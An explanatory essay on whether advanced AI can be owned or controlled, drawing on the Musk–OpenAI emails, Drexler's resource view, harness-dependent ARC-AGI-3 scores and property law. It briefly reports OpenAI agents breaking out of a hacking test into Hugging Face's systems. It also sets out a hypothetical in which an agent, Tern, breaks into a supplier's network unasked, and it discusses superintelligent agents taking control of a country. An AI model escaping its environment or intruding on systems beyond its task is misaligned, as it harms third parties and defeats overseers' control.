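# Can anyone own or control advanced AI capabilities?

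## What it means to say that someone controls AI

One of the main disputes about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is who controls it and what such control would amount to. Researchers, company heads and politicians warn that a single firm, government or person could come to control the most capable AI systems and, through them, everybody else. These warnings mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, or whose existence is in dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* uses "superintelligence" in roughly this sense, but notes that President Trump applies the word to AI in general. Definitions of AGI also vary. In reports on the same lawsuit, ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle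 with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* defines it as better-than-human AI, while Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* defines it as human-level AI.

### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

The fear that someone else will control AI dates back to the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes an email from that year in which Musk was still complaining about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

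In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to worry about control within their own organization. They had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing hardware, and they began to negotiate the creation of a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

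Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, answered a week later. The structure, they wrote, gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, and that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They believed neither. Once the company was really on track to AGI, they argued, it would matter far more than any individual in it, so a threat to walk out would lose its force. By the emails' timestamps, Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. (The same email says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an AGI dictatorship. Tom's Hardware credits the line to Musk, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote it, as a fear of his that they shared.)

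OpenAI published the exchange while Musk was suing it, in a post that argues its own side, and it chose which messages to include. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its finding, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

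The founders were bargaining over shares, board seats and a job title, which are all means of controlling a company. In their email, Sutskever and Brockman go from control of the company to control of the AGI, and then to dictatorship, without arguing for either step. Either step might fail. Someone could run a company whose system does not reliably obey it, or have an obedient system but face ten rivals with equally good ones.

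More recent statements have the same gap. *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as saying in a September 2026 interview that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country". The first "control" means getting machines to follow orders, and the second means getting people to give way. In July, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said of today's AI systems that "nobody really controls them", although the head of the company nominally does. He may well be right both times, as the September claim is conditional and concerns future systems, while the July claim describes present ones. But a reader who notices only the word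 "control" in both may think he contradicted himself.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put more conditions on his version. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI* quotes him comparing powerful AI to a "country of geniuses" with 50 million people, each abler than any Nobel Prize winner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that if one country's military "owned and controlled" all of it and other countries had nothing equivalent, it is hard to see how the others could defend themselves. His argument requires three separate conditions, that the military owns the AI, that it controls the AI, and that no other country has an equivalent.

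### How a model is made and used

Developers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. Computers feed it examples (mostly text, for a language model), compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, people or programs score whole answers and actions, and the computers adjust the numbers to favour whatever scored well. The developer chooses the examples and the scoring, but has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

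Model weights are the numbers produced by training. They are stored in a file that can be copied like any other. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. Running a trained model to get outputs or actions is called inference. With enough compute, meaning processing hardware and time on it, a single file can support thousands of inference runs at once. Training also requires compute, and training the leading models requires a great deal of it.

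The weights do nothing while stored on a disk, and a running model only turns an input into an output. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps notes for it between steps, and lets it try again after a failure. A model becomes an AI agent when its harness runs in a loop towards a goal. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model picks the next one. This can continue for hours with nobody watching. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, which a program that only answered questions could not have done.

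Capability is what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes under stated conditions, including the harness and the compute. The warnings are about general capability, which extends across many kinds of task, including tasks that nobody specified in advance.

Developers let other people use a model in two main ways. With a hosted service, the developer or a partner keeps the weights and runs the model, and customers send requests over the internet. The operator can log those requests, refuse some of them, and close a customer's account. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. After that, the developer cannot recall the copies or cut off a user by closing an account.

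### Six senses of control

"A controls AI" can mean at least six things. They often occur together, which is presumably why one word covers them all, but each can occur without the others. The fourth row of the table refers to an episode in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay. The last row leads back to the first.

| Sense | What its holder has | Having it without the next |
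|---|---|---|
| Possession | A copy of the weights, together with the means to run them | A government seizes a data centre and runs the foreign model it finds there. The developer shuts that government out of its hosted service, and so out of every later version. |
| Access | The use of a model that someone else runs | A subscriber to a chatbot can put it to work all day, and cannot keep a competitor from subscribing too. |
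| Exclusion | The ability to keep others from having an equivalent capability | A state withholds advanced chips and keeps a rival's models a generation behind. It has no switch for the weaker models that the rival does run. |
| Shut-off power | The ability to stop a model from running, or a user from reaching it | A US export order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models, on Persuasion's account. Switching a model off does not get it to do anything. |
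| Direction | The ability to get a system to do what its holder intends and to refrain from the rest | A mathematician has a model check a proof, and it does exactly what she asked. Nobody has to give way to her because of it. |
| Power over others | The ability to bring about outcomes that other people would resist | A campaign rents a model, wins a vote that its opponents fought hard, and never holds a copy of the weights. |

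Anyone who possesses AI possesses a particular model. Amodei worries that governments could seize data centres in their countries and use them to run frontier AI, but he worries about this less than he worries about China, because being able to run a model does not give a government the ability to push the frontier. A seized copy stays as good as it was when it was taken, while other people's models improve.

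Companies most like to talk about control in the sense of access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a few companies are "using and controlling superintelligence" with one in which people at large hold the power, and he promises to put general AI in as many hands as possible. Wider access alone would not change the operator's position, since a billion users of a hosted service would all depend on whoever runs it. Altman seems to recognize this, as he writes in the same document that access is not enough and that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes, though he does not specify which decisions or processes.

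Exclusion, unlike the other senses of control, depends on what others have. A developer can lose it suddenly, without changing anything itself, when someone else finishes training an equally good model. Amodei's argument about the military that owns the geniuses depends on exclusion. It assumes that other countries have no equivalent, and its conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption.

Direction has at least two layers, the orders a system receives and the training that shapes it. When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo about concentration of power, he listed who gives orders to the AI systems, who chooses the values that training is meant to instil, and who decides which tasks the systems will refuse for ordinary users. Orders arrive during inference and can come from any customer. The values and most of the refusals come from training, and so from the developer. Two parties can therefore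 each direct part of one system, and they may want different things from it. It is also possible that nobody directs a system. The Persuasion essay argues that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, and so could not be anyone's tools. That is a prediction about machines nobody has built, but if it is correct, holding the weights of such a system would give no direction over it.

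Amodei gives a reason to keep power over others separate from the other five senses in the table. He writes that AI companies have large data centres, frontier models, the most expertise in using them, and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, though he still counts them as a danger. By his description, a company could be strong in those five senses and still fall short on power over others.

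The table does not include shares or board seats. These give a person authority over the people who possess, run and train the model, but that authority depends on those people's willingness to follow instructions. Musk and his co-founders disagreed about this in 2017, when he said that his co-founders could always leave and they replied that leaving would soon have little effect.

### One model, five claimants

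A hypothetical case helps distinguish the senses of control. A developer trains a model, Tern, and keeps the weights secret. It has no data centre of its own, so a cloud company stores a copy under contract and runs it. Both firms have their offices in one state, whose government can forbid them to run Tern or to serve particular users. An insurance firm rents Tern through the hosted service and sets it up as an agent to find and repair weaknesses in the insurer's own software. A thief has also copied the weights and runs them on machines abroad. The insurer's agent follows a fault in the software to a supplier's network and, without being asked, breaks in and repairs what it finds there too.

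If control means possession, the thief has a surprising amount of control over Tern, with both the file and the machines to run it. The developer has the file and a contract to use someone else's machines. The cloud company has the machines and a copy of the file, which is everything it physically needs to run Tern, but it has few legal rights to the model and may run it only on the developer's terms. The insurer has no copy, but it has access to Tern, which is enough for most of what it wants.

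Nobody can exclude others from Tern's capabilities any more. Until the spring, the developer could exclude at least the firms that were unable to train an equally good model. The state can keep people on its own territory from using Tern, but the thief is outside that territory, and a rival laboratory with an equivalent model may be too.

The power to shut Tern off is widely shared. The insurer can stop its own agent, the developer can close the insurer's account, the cloud company can cut off the machines, and the state can order the developer or the cloud company to act. These actions affect only the hosted copy. The thief's copy keeps running until the thief, the owner of the thief's machines or a foreign government stops it. Who can switch Tern off therefore depends on which copy is meant, and there could be twenty copies rather than two.

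It is harder to say who directs Tern. The developer shaped its general behaviour in training, and the insurer wrote its instructions. On most nights Tern did what both wanted, but on the night of the break-in it did something neither had intended, although arguably the insurer got what it had carelessly asked for. The thief can give the other copy any instructions, and may be able to train the refusals out of it, but can be no surer than the developer of what it will do when left alone.

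The remaining question is whether anyone had power over others. The supplier would have refused the intrusion if asked, so something happened that another party would have resisted. It is less clear that anybody had the power to bring it about, since nobody chose it or could have counted on it. Suppose the insurer noticed the intrusion, liked the result, and told the agent to do the same to a competitor. Whether the insurer would then have power over the competitor depends on facts missing from the story: whether the agent would comply, whether the competitor has its own Tern on guard, and how soon the police would arrive.

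## What is being controlled: an ability, a resource or an agent

Tern, the hypothetical model, is a file, and it is fairly clear what it means to hold, copy or delete a file. The warnings are about controlling "intelligence" or "superintelligence", which is less clear because each word can refer to an ability, a resource or an agent.

An ability belongs to some system, as fluency in French belongs to a speaker. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses this sense when it defines AGI as a system's ability to learn any skill people can, with no more effort than people need. A resource, like electricity or office space, is something people divide, rent out and combine. An agent has aims and acts on them. People who write about controlling AI differ on which of these they mean, usually without saying so. Altman treats general AI as a resource when he promises to put it in as many hands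 as possible. Kokotajlo's "army of superintelligences" consists of agents, since only an agent can follow or disobey an order. Amodei's country of geniuses is partly a resource and partly a group of agents, because its 50 million members think like people but a military could own them all.

### Drexler's case for a resource

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has made the most sustained case for seeing advanced AI as a resource. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collects papers he had circulated among AI safety researchers since 2016. Many of those researchers expected AI development to lead to a single agent that would rewrite itself, become far more capable than people and pursue some goal in the world. Drexler thought they were relying too much on analogies with animals and humans.

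His argument starts from the difference between learning and doing. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. Humans normally combine the two, but they can be separated. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems, and people would still call him intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from doing by freezing the weights once training ends and releasing a fixed product. The system that learns can also be different from the one that acts. For example, a carmaker can pool the driving experience of its whole fleet, train one new model on it centrally, and send every car the same update.

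He then points out that people can run a finished model millions of times on thousands of machines, connect it to other models (a vision model to a vehicle controller, for instance), and end each run when its task is done. No animal is like this, and it is hard even to say how many intelligences such an arrangement contains.

So far the argument accounts only for a large collection of narrow skills, but the warnings are about general capability. Drexler argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change itself to do so. Building new systems is therefore one more service, alongside translating, designing and proving theorems. A collection of services that includes it can grow to cover any task, even if no single member can do everything. Drexler calls this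 "comprehensive AI services" and intends "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in AGI. The general ability then belongs to what he calls "a pool of functionality".

He concludes that even superhuman intelligence can be a resource that people allocate, and need not be an entity. His premises support this conclusion, which is weaker than the claim that intelligence is not an entity. His later essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* makes the stronger claim in its title and last sentence. But just before that sentence, he writes only that superintelligent AI "can take the form" of a pool of resources, and he acknowledges in a footnote that powerful AI agents are possible.

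*The Resource Frame*, which Drexler revised in January 2026, also explains why people expect AI to be an entity. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every mind humans had met before AI had a drive to survive. Training instead selects model parameters that do well on tasks, and it does not reward the model's own survival. Drexler does not conclude that AI systems cannot pursue goals. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want power and want to survive, and the models can reproduce those patterns. He thinks different training or design could change this behaviour.

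*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of twenty-seven articles, describes how people might organize AI as a resource. Several models draft competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialized systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets, while others monitor the results. The paper compares this to the way institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon without any single person understanding the whole project.

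Large language models fit the argument's point about copying very well, since one model can fill thousands of roles at once. But they undercut Drexler's 2019 expectation that specialized systems would provide specialized services, because a single model now translates, summarizes and writes code. He has since acknowledged that this makes general agents easier to build than he had supposed.

### Agents, and pools that act like agents

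In a 2019 report, Drexler claims that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" because services could deliver whatever such an agent would. But companies are building agents, and customers want them. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI invites customers to delegate tasks to its latest flagship model with more confidence in the model's judgment, and calls the model the best in the world at using a computer. An assistant that finishes a long job alone saves its user more time than one that stops for approval at every step, so companies have a commercial reason to build agents even if nobody strictly needs them.

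Drexler always counted task-focused agents as services, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes today's "agentic" products as organized work on tasks, without autonomous pursuit of goals. An agent that has to repair one program by Friday gains nothing from amassing money or resisting shutdown. Drexler argues that competition in markets and war pushes people to hand fast tactical choices to AI, but that strategic choices depend less on speed and leave people time to weigh advice.

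This seems right for the agent with the Friday deadline. It is less convincing for a system whose owner tells it to keep making money indefinitely, and Drexler thinks it possible, even likely, that people will build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals. He also expected that somebody would build AGI unless others actively prevented them, because so many people want it. So there could be many agents even if he is right that they are unnecessary.

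Another objection is that a pool of services might behave as one agent. Suppose one service stores an objective, another splits it into tasks, several more carry them out, and a last one checks the results and sends failures back. Each component only performs its own step, but the whole pursues the objective persistently and works around obstacles. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a harness runs a single model in a loop, and on a larger scale in a company whose employees each just do their jobs.

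Drexler replies that a pool of services has a structure that a single agent lacks. A client can put a question to one service and then to its competitor, but treating the two as a single entity assumes that this option doesn't exist. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach one outcome when all of them would prefer another. Designers can also set services against one another, with some proposing plans and others criticizing them, and services that are fixed functions cannot negotiate a conspiracy.

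These replies show that a pool need not act as one agent. Whether a particular pool does depends on how it is connected, and Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident. Someone could also produce it deliberately. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a model will usually want them all working towards its goals, and it may see maintaining a permanent group of critics as an expense.

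*The Resource Frame* argues that people who expect dangerous autonomy have to show that it arises in every sufficiently capable AI, whereas Drexler needs only one design in which it does not. That is fair if the question is whether a manageable design exists, but who ends up in control depends on which designs people choose. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, reads his work as an attempt to show what people could build, not as a straightforward prediction of what they will.

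### One model, two scores

The thief in the Tern example took the weights. Test results from September 2026 suggest that whether he also got all of Tern's capability depends on what else he has.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing, and scores better by using fewer actions relative to a human baseline. People can solve all the games. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

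The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the software around it supplies the earlier material again. Astra can reason privately before it makes a move. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only whatever notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense the record of the game when it gets long (a step called compaction).

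OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work the game out afresh at every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer could use.

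ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

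The two headline scores come from different rows, but comparing both harnesses at maximum effort only narrows the gap from 37 points to about 36. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also cost less ($23,457 against $26,098). The Provider Adapter run cost less at every level of effort, so a smaller budget doesn't explain the Standard harness's weaker results.

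Each row tests one model at one setting, so the difference across a row comes from the software around the model. Any description of what Astra can do should therefore include the harness and the compute. Capability on a given set of tasks is a function C(m, h, c) of the model m, the harness h and the compute c. Someone who holds the weights has the model but still needs a harness and compute.

The harness did not supply the skill. Its memory features contain no knowledge of the games, and with similar features GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in July. That test used the public games, and its harness may have differed somewhat from the September one. The model matters a great deal even when the harness stays the same. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports compare the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the two scores come from different harnesses.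 TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' harness, against an official score of 30.16%. Strands makes harness software and is advertising its own product, so the claim deserves some suspicion. If it holds up, a company that had no role in training the model more than tripled its score, and someone who stole a good model's weights but had a poor harness might soon get a better one.

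The scores are also weak evidence of capability outside the games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The gap between harnesses could be much smaller or larger on other work. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no such tools.

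The games also complicate Drexler's separation of learning from doing. Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays, as he says of released models. But by the last level, the system has learned rules through acting, and it keeps them in its notes and retained reasoning. The separation therefore holds for the weights but not for a running system whose harness has a memory. Anyone who wants to control that system has to ask who stores the memory and who can read it, as well as who has the weights.

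### Whether "controlling intelligence" is a category mistake

If intelligence is an ability, talk of controlling it may seem confused. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who made the phrase "category mistake" famous, imagined a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. According to this objection, someone who asks who will own superintelligence makes a similar mistake by treating an ability as an object. Nobody can own fluency in French, for example. A person can buy a dictionary or hire an interpreter, but the interpreter is still the one who is fluent.

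*Why intelligence isn't a thing* lends this some support by calling intelligence a capacity and a property of systems. But the same sentence also calls it a resource, and an ability is not quite a resource. Nobody can store half of an interpreter's fluency, for example. When people copy or rent "intelligence", they copy a model or rent time on one. Drexler's resource account is best read as describing models, which have the ability, and time on them, which allows a system to exercise it.

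Read that way, it also answers the charge, because people often control abilities indirectly. Suppose a court has only one interpreter for the language a defendant speaks. The official who sets her hours and switches her microphone on and off decides whether anyone in the room benefits from her fluency. Turning the microphone off leaves her just as fluent but stops her from interpreting for them. That official has most of the control over her fluency that anyone could sensibly want.

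With AI, the model has the ability, and the conditions for using it include the harness and the compute. Someone who controls these conditions can weaken the ability without removing it or changing the weights. At maximum effort, for example, Astra scored more than a third lower without OpenAI's memory features. In some ways a model's holder also has more control than the interpreter's employer, who cannot copy her or stop her from resigning. Having this control does not settle whether the law treats any of it as property.

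Part of the charge is still right, though. The court controls its interpreter but not the language, because another speaker could move to town. Similarly, "this company controls superintelligence" may mean that the company controls certain systems that have the ability, or that it controls every such system. Most of the frightening conclusions need the stronger claim. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote of control over "the AGI". By writing "the", they assumed that there would be only one, so they did not have to argue that others couldn't have one too.

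### Who could be in control

If what is controlled is an ability, nobody controls intelligence as such, and control has to be assessed separately for each bearer of the ability and each condition for using it. Using an ability requires every condition to be met, so a party can prevent its use by removing just one. This makes it easier to be one of several parties that can block the ability's use than to be the one party that can put it to work. In the Tern example, the cloud company can stop the hosted copy by withdrawing its machines, but it may be unable to get anything useful out of Tern without the developer's software.

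If AI is a resource, a party can control more or less of it. As with water rights, the useful questions include how much of the supply each party has and who could cut off whom. One party could hold a monopoly, or many could hold a share. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* says that the key question is what "we" should do with AI. That "we" includes companies with data centres, people who rent a little time on them, and people who have no access at all. Drexler does list the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of AI services, and he writes that his approach directs attention to what humans might choose to do with their capabilities. Because a resource cannot refuse an order, anyone who finds the resource answer reassuring about rebellious machines should probably worry more about concentrated ownership.

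If advanced AI is an agent, the system itself may be what controls its capabilities. Control then depends mainly on who directs the agent, and possessing the weights or a switch matters only insofar as it affects what the agent does. Some agents exceed their instructions, which is one reason to take seriously the possibility that the system is in control. Kokotajlo's warning about the army depends on agents being capable enough to overpower a country and also as compliant as a resource. Both can be true, since human armies mostly obey, but the warning needs a separate argument that the agents would obey.

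The same weights can be a resource or an agent, depending on how they are used. The insurer gave Tern a goal, tools and a loop to run in, so it had an agent to control. If it had only asked Tern to list the faults in a piece of code, it would have been using a resource.

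## Whether a general capability can be owned

Someone can possess a model's weights without owning them, because possession is a matter of fact and ownership is a matter of law. Thomas Merrill, in *Property and the Right to Exclude* (1998), illustrates the difference with a customer who picks up a novel in a bookshop and starts reading. The customer possesses the book, but the shop owns it until he pays and can tell him to buy it or put it down. The thief who copied Tern also possesses something he doesn't own, although the owner still has the original. Whether anyone could also own what Tern is able to do depends on what ownership is, which legal theorists disagree about.

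### What an owner has

"Property" can mean a thing, such as a field, or a person's legal position regarding it. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers switched between the two meanings without noticing. He broke the legal position down into relations between people. The owner of a field has a claim that her neighbour keep off it, which is equivalent to the neighbour having a duty to keep off. She has a privilege of walking on it, meaning only that she has no duty to stay away. She has a power to sell it, meaning she can choose to change who owes what to whom. She also has an immunity against the neighbour's selling it, because he lacks that power.

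People often confuse a privilege, which is a freedom to act, with a claim, which places a duty on others. Hohfeld imagines the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody if he gets the salad, and they don't wrong him if they hold on to the dish. A developer is in much the same position with a general capability. It is free to build a model that can do almost any office job, and its rivals are free to build another. Saying that the developer "owns" the capability suggests that its rivals have a duty not to build such a model, but no such duty follows from the developer's own freedom. Hohfeld found the same mistake in the reasoning of Lord Lindley, a senior British judge, who inferred from a man's liberty to trade that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent him.

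In his essay "Ownership" (1961), the Oxford lawyer Tony Honoré listed eleven "incidents" that an owner normally has, including the rights to possess, use and manage a thing and the duty not to use it harmfully. An owner can lack some of them, but someone who has them all is an owner in the full sense. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* translates the list into Hohfeld's terms, as a group of rights, privileges, powers and immunities with matching burdens on other people.

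For Merrill, the right to exclude others matters more than any other element of property. A person has property in a scarce and valued resource if and only if he has the right to exclude others from it, whatever else he may do with it. The resource can be intangible, as with a novelist's copyright.

James Penner's *The Idea of Property in Law* (1997) also makes exclusion central, but asks which things people can have such rights over. Under his separability thesis, only things "contingently associated with any particular owner" can be property (quoted in Toomey's *Property's Boundaries*, 2023). A bicycle qualifies because nothing important changes when it gets a new owner, except whose it is. Talents, eyesight and friendships are too closely tied to the people who have them to qualify.

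Toomey thinks that ownership is absolute control, so that nobody can own what nobody could control even in principle. He objects to Merrill's account on the grounds that a landmine keeps people off a field without owning it. That seems unfair, because Merrill was writing about a right to exclude, and a landmine has no rights. Toomey's objection to Penner is better. Relativity is only contingently Einstein's, since somebody else could have discovered it, yet it makes little sense to say that anyone could own it. Toomey's account makes control a condition of ownership, so it can't reassure anyone who hopes to get control of AI by owning it.

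### Eleven incidents and four candidates

Economists also classify goods by whether they are rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and whether they are excludable, meaning the holder can keep people from using them. A sandwich is both. Fish in the open sea are rival but not easily excludable, a film behind a paywall is excludable but not rival, and a published theorem is neither. Excludability here is practical and depends on locks, distance and secrecy, whereas Merrill's right to exclude is legal.

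An accelerator chip, the kind of processor that trains and runs AI models, is rival and excludable. A model's weights are not rival, although each running copy needs its own chips, and they are excludable only while nobody leaks them. Producing a model's outputs uses chip time, which is rival, but anyone can copy the outputs once they exist. The capability itself is not rival, and how excludable it is depends on how hard it is for others to build an equivalent system.

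The table applies Honoré's incidents to these four candidates. The weights are those of a model that its developer keeps secret, and the outputs are what a hosted model produces for one paying customer.

| Incident | Accelerator chip | Copy of the weights | Stream of outputs | The capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession (exclusive physical control) | Fits. It sits in one rack at a time. | Strains. A second copy can exist without the holder's knowledge. | Strains. Customer and operator may both keep the text. | Fails. There is nothing to hold apart from a system. |
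| Use | Fits. | Fits, given chips and a harness. | Fits, within the operator's terms. | Strains. People use it only by running a system that has it. |
| Management (deciding who may use it and how) | Fits. | Fits, until a copy leaks. | Strains. The operator sets most of the terms. | Fails. Someone with an equivalent system needs no permission. |
| Income | Fits. Owners rent chips by the hour. | Fits. The holder sells access. | Fits. The customer can sell finished work. | Strains. Particular systems earn it, and rivals erode it. |
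| Capital (selling, consuming or destroying it) | Fits. | Strains. A seller can keep a copy. | Strains. A seller can keep the text. | Fails. Deleting one model leaves the ability in others. |
| Security (others cannot simply take it over) | Fits. | Strains. A thief takes a copy and leaves the original. | Strains. The operator may close the account. | Fails. A rival can match it and take nothing. |
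| Transmissibility (passing to heirs or successors) | Fits. | Fits. | Strains. Saved work passes on, but the subscription may not. | Fails. Only systems pass on. |
| No fixed end date | Fits, though chips wear out. | Fits, though newer models overtake it. | Fails. It stops when the contract does. | Strains. The ability lasts, but a lead over others does not. |
| Duty not to use it harmfully | Fits. | Fits. | Fits. | Strains. A user can answer for one system, and nobody for all of them. |
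| Liability to seizure for debt | Fits. | Strains. The debtor may hide a copy. | Strains. Creditors can take saved work and little else. | Fails. A bailiff could take only machines and files. |
| Residue (what returns to the owner when a lease ends) | Fits. The chip comes back. | Strains. The licensee may only claim to have deleted its copy. | Fails. The customer never leased anything out. | Fails. Nothing comes back. |

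A chip can be owned in the same way as a tractor. The weights fit imperfectly in five rows of the table, each time because someone can take a copy while the original stays where it is. Owners of films and software have had this problem for decades. The capability doesn't fit cleanly in any row. It fits partly in some, such as use and income, but only because people can use or earn income from a particular system that has the capability.

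A general capability fails seven of Honoré's eleven incidents of ownership, but that doesn't quite settle whether it can be owned, because Honoré allowed that an owner might lack several. The capability's holder also lacks the right to exclude others, which Merrill thinks is indispensable to property, since no general rule requires other people to stay away from an ability.

### The case against property in a capability

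The argument that nobody could own a capability has four premises, all roughly true: a capability is not a distinct thing, using it doesn't use it up, another person can gain it without taking anything, and nobody can list its uses in advance. But legal systems give people exclusive rights over patented inventions, know-how, business goodwill and electricity, and each of these has at least one of the features that are supposed to rule out ownership.

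Goodwill is the custom that a business attracts through its reputation. The British judge Lord Macnaghten said in 1901 that it could not exist apart from a business, but people still buy and sell it along with the business. Electricity was harder to treat as property. German courts in the 1890s refused to call tapping a power supply theft, because electricity was not a thing, and in 1900 the legislature had to create a separate offence. So the law can extend something like ownership to things that are hardly distinct objects, though it may need a statute to do so.

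Because a capability is not a distinct thing, people can trade it only by trading the model that has it. Similarly, a horse's speed is separable from the horse's owner, as Penner requires, but not from the horse. Buyers pay more for a fast horse, and they get the speed by getting the animal. The buyer of a capable model has no grounds to object when someone else acquires a more capable one, just as the owner of a fast horse has none when a neighbour acquires a faster one.

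Using a capability doesn't diminish it, but this matters little to whether it can be owned, because the same is true of inventions and know-how. It does remove one common reason for property, which is the need to decide who gets to use something. Two farmers can't plant different crops in the same furrow, but two companies can use the same method at once without interfering with each other. Legislators grant patents mainly to reward invention, which is a reason for a limited right. Electricity differs from a capability because customers use it up, and suppliers can meter it. When AI companies charge by the unit, they meter inference, which uses up chip time and power but leaves the model as capable as before.

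The third premise, that others can gain a capability without taking anything, is more damaging to the case for ownership. A rival can train its own model, or distil one from another model's outputs. The same is true of know-how, because a competitor who works out a secret process independently does no wrong. *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, by Lemley, therefore defends rights in secrets as intellectual property, not as traditional property. Similarly, a restaurant's goodwill gives it no claim to keep its regulars when a better place opens next door. Toomey suggests that intellectual property might roughly track the real but temporary control that people have over what they discover. That fairly describes the position of a laboratory whose model is still ahead. Patents go further, since they bind even someone who invents the same device independently. The law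 could therefore forbid people to reach a capability independently, if it could specify what they must not do.

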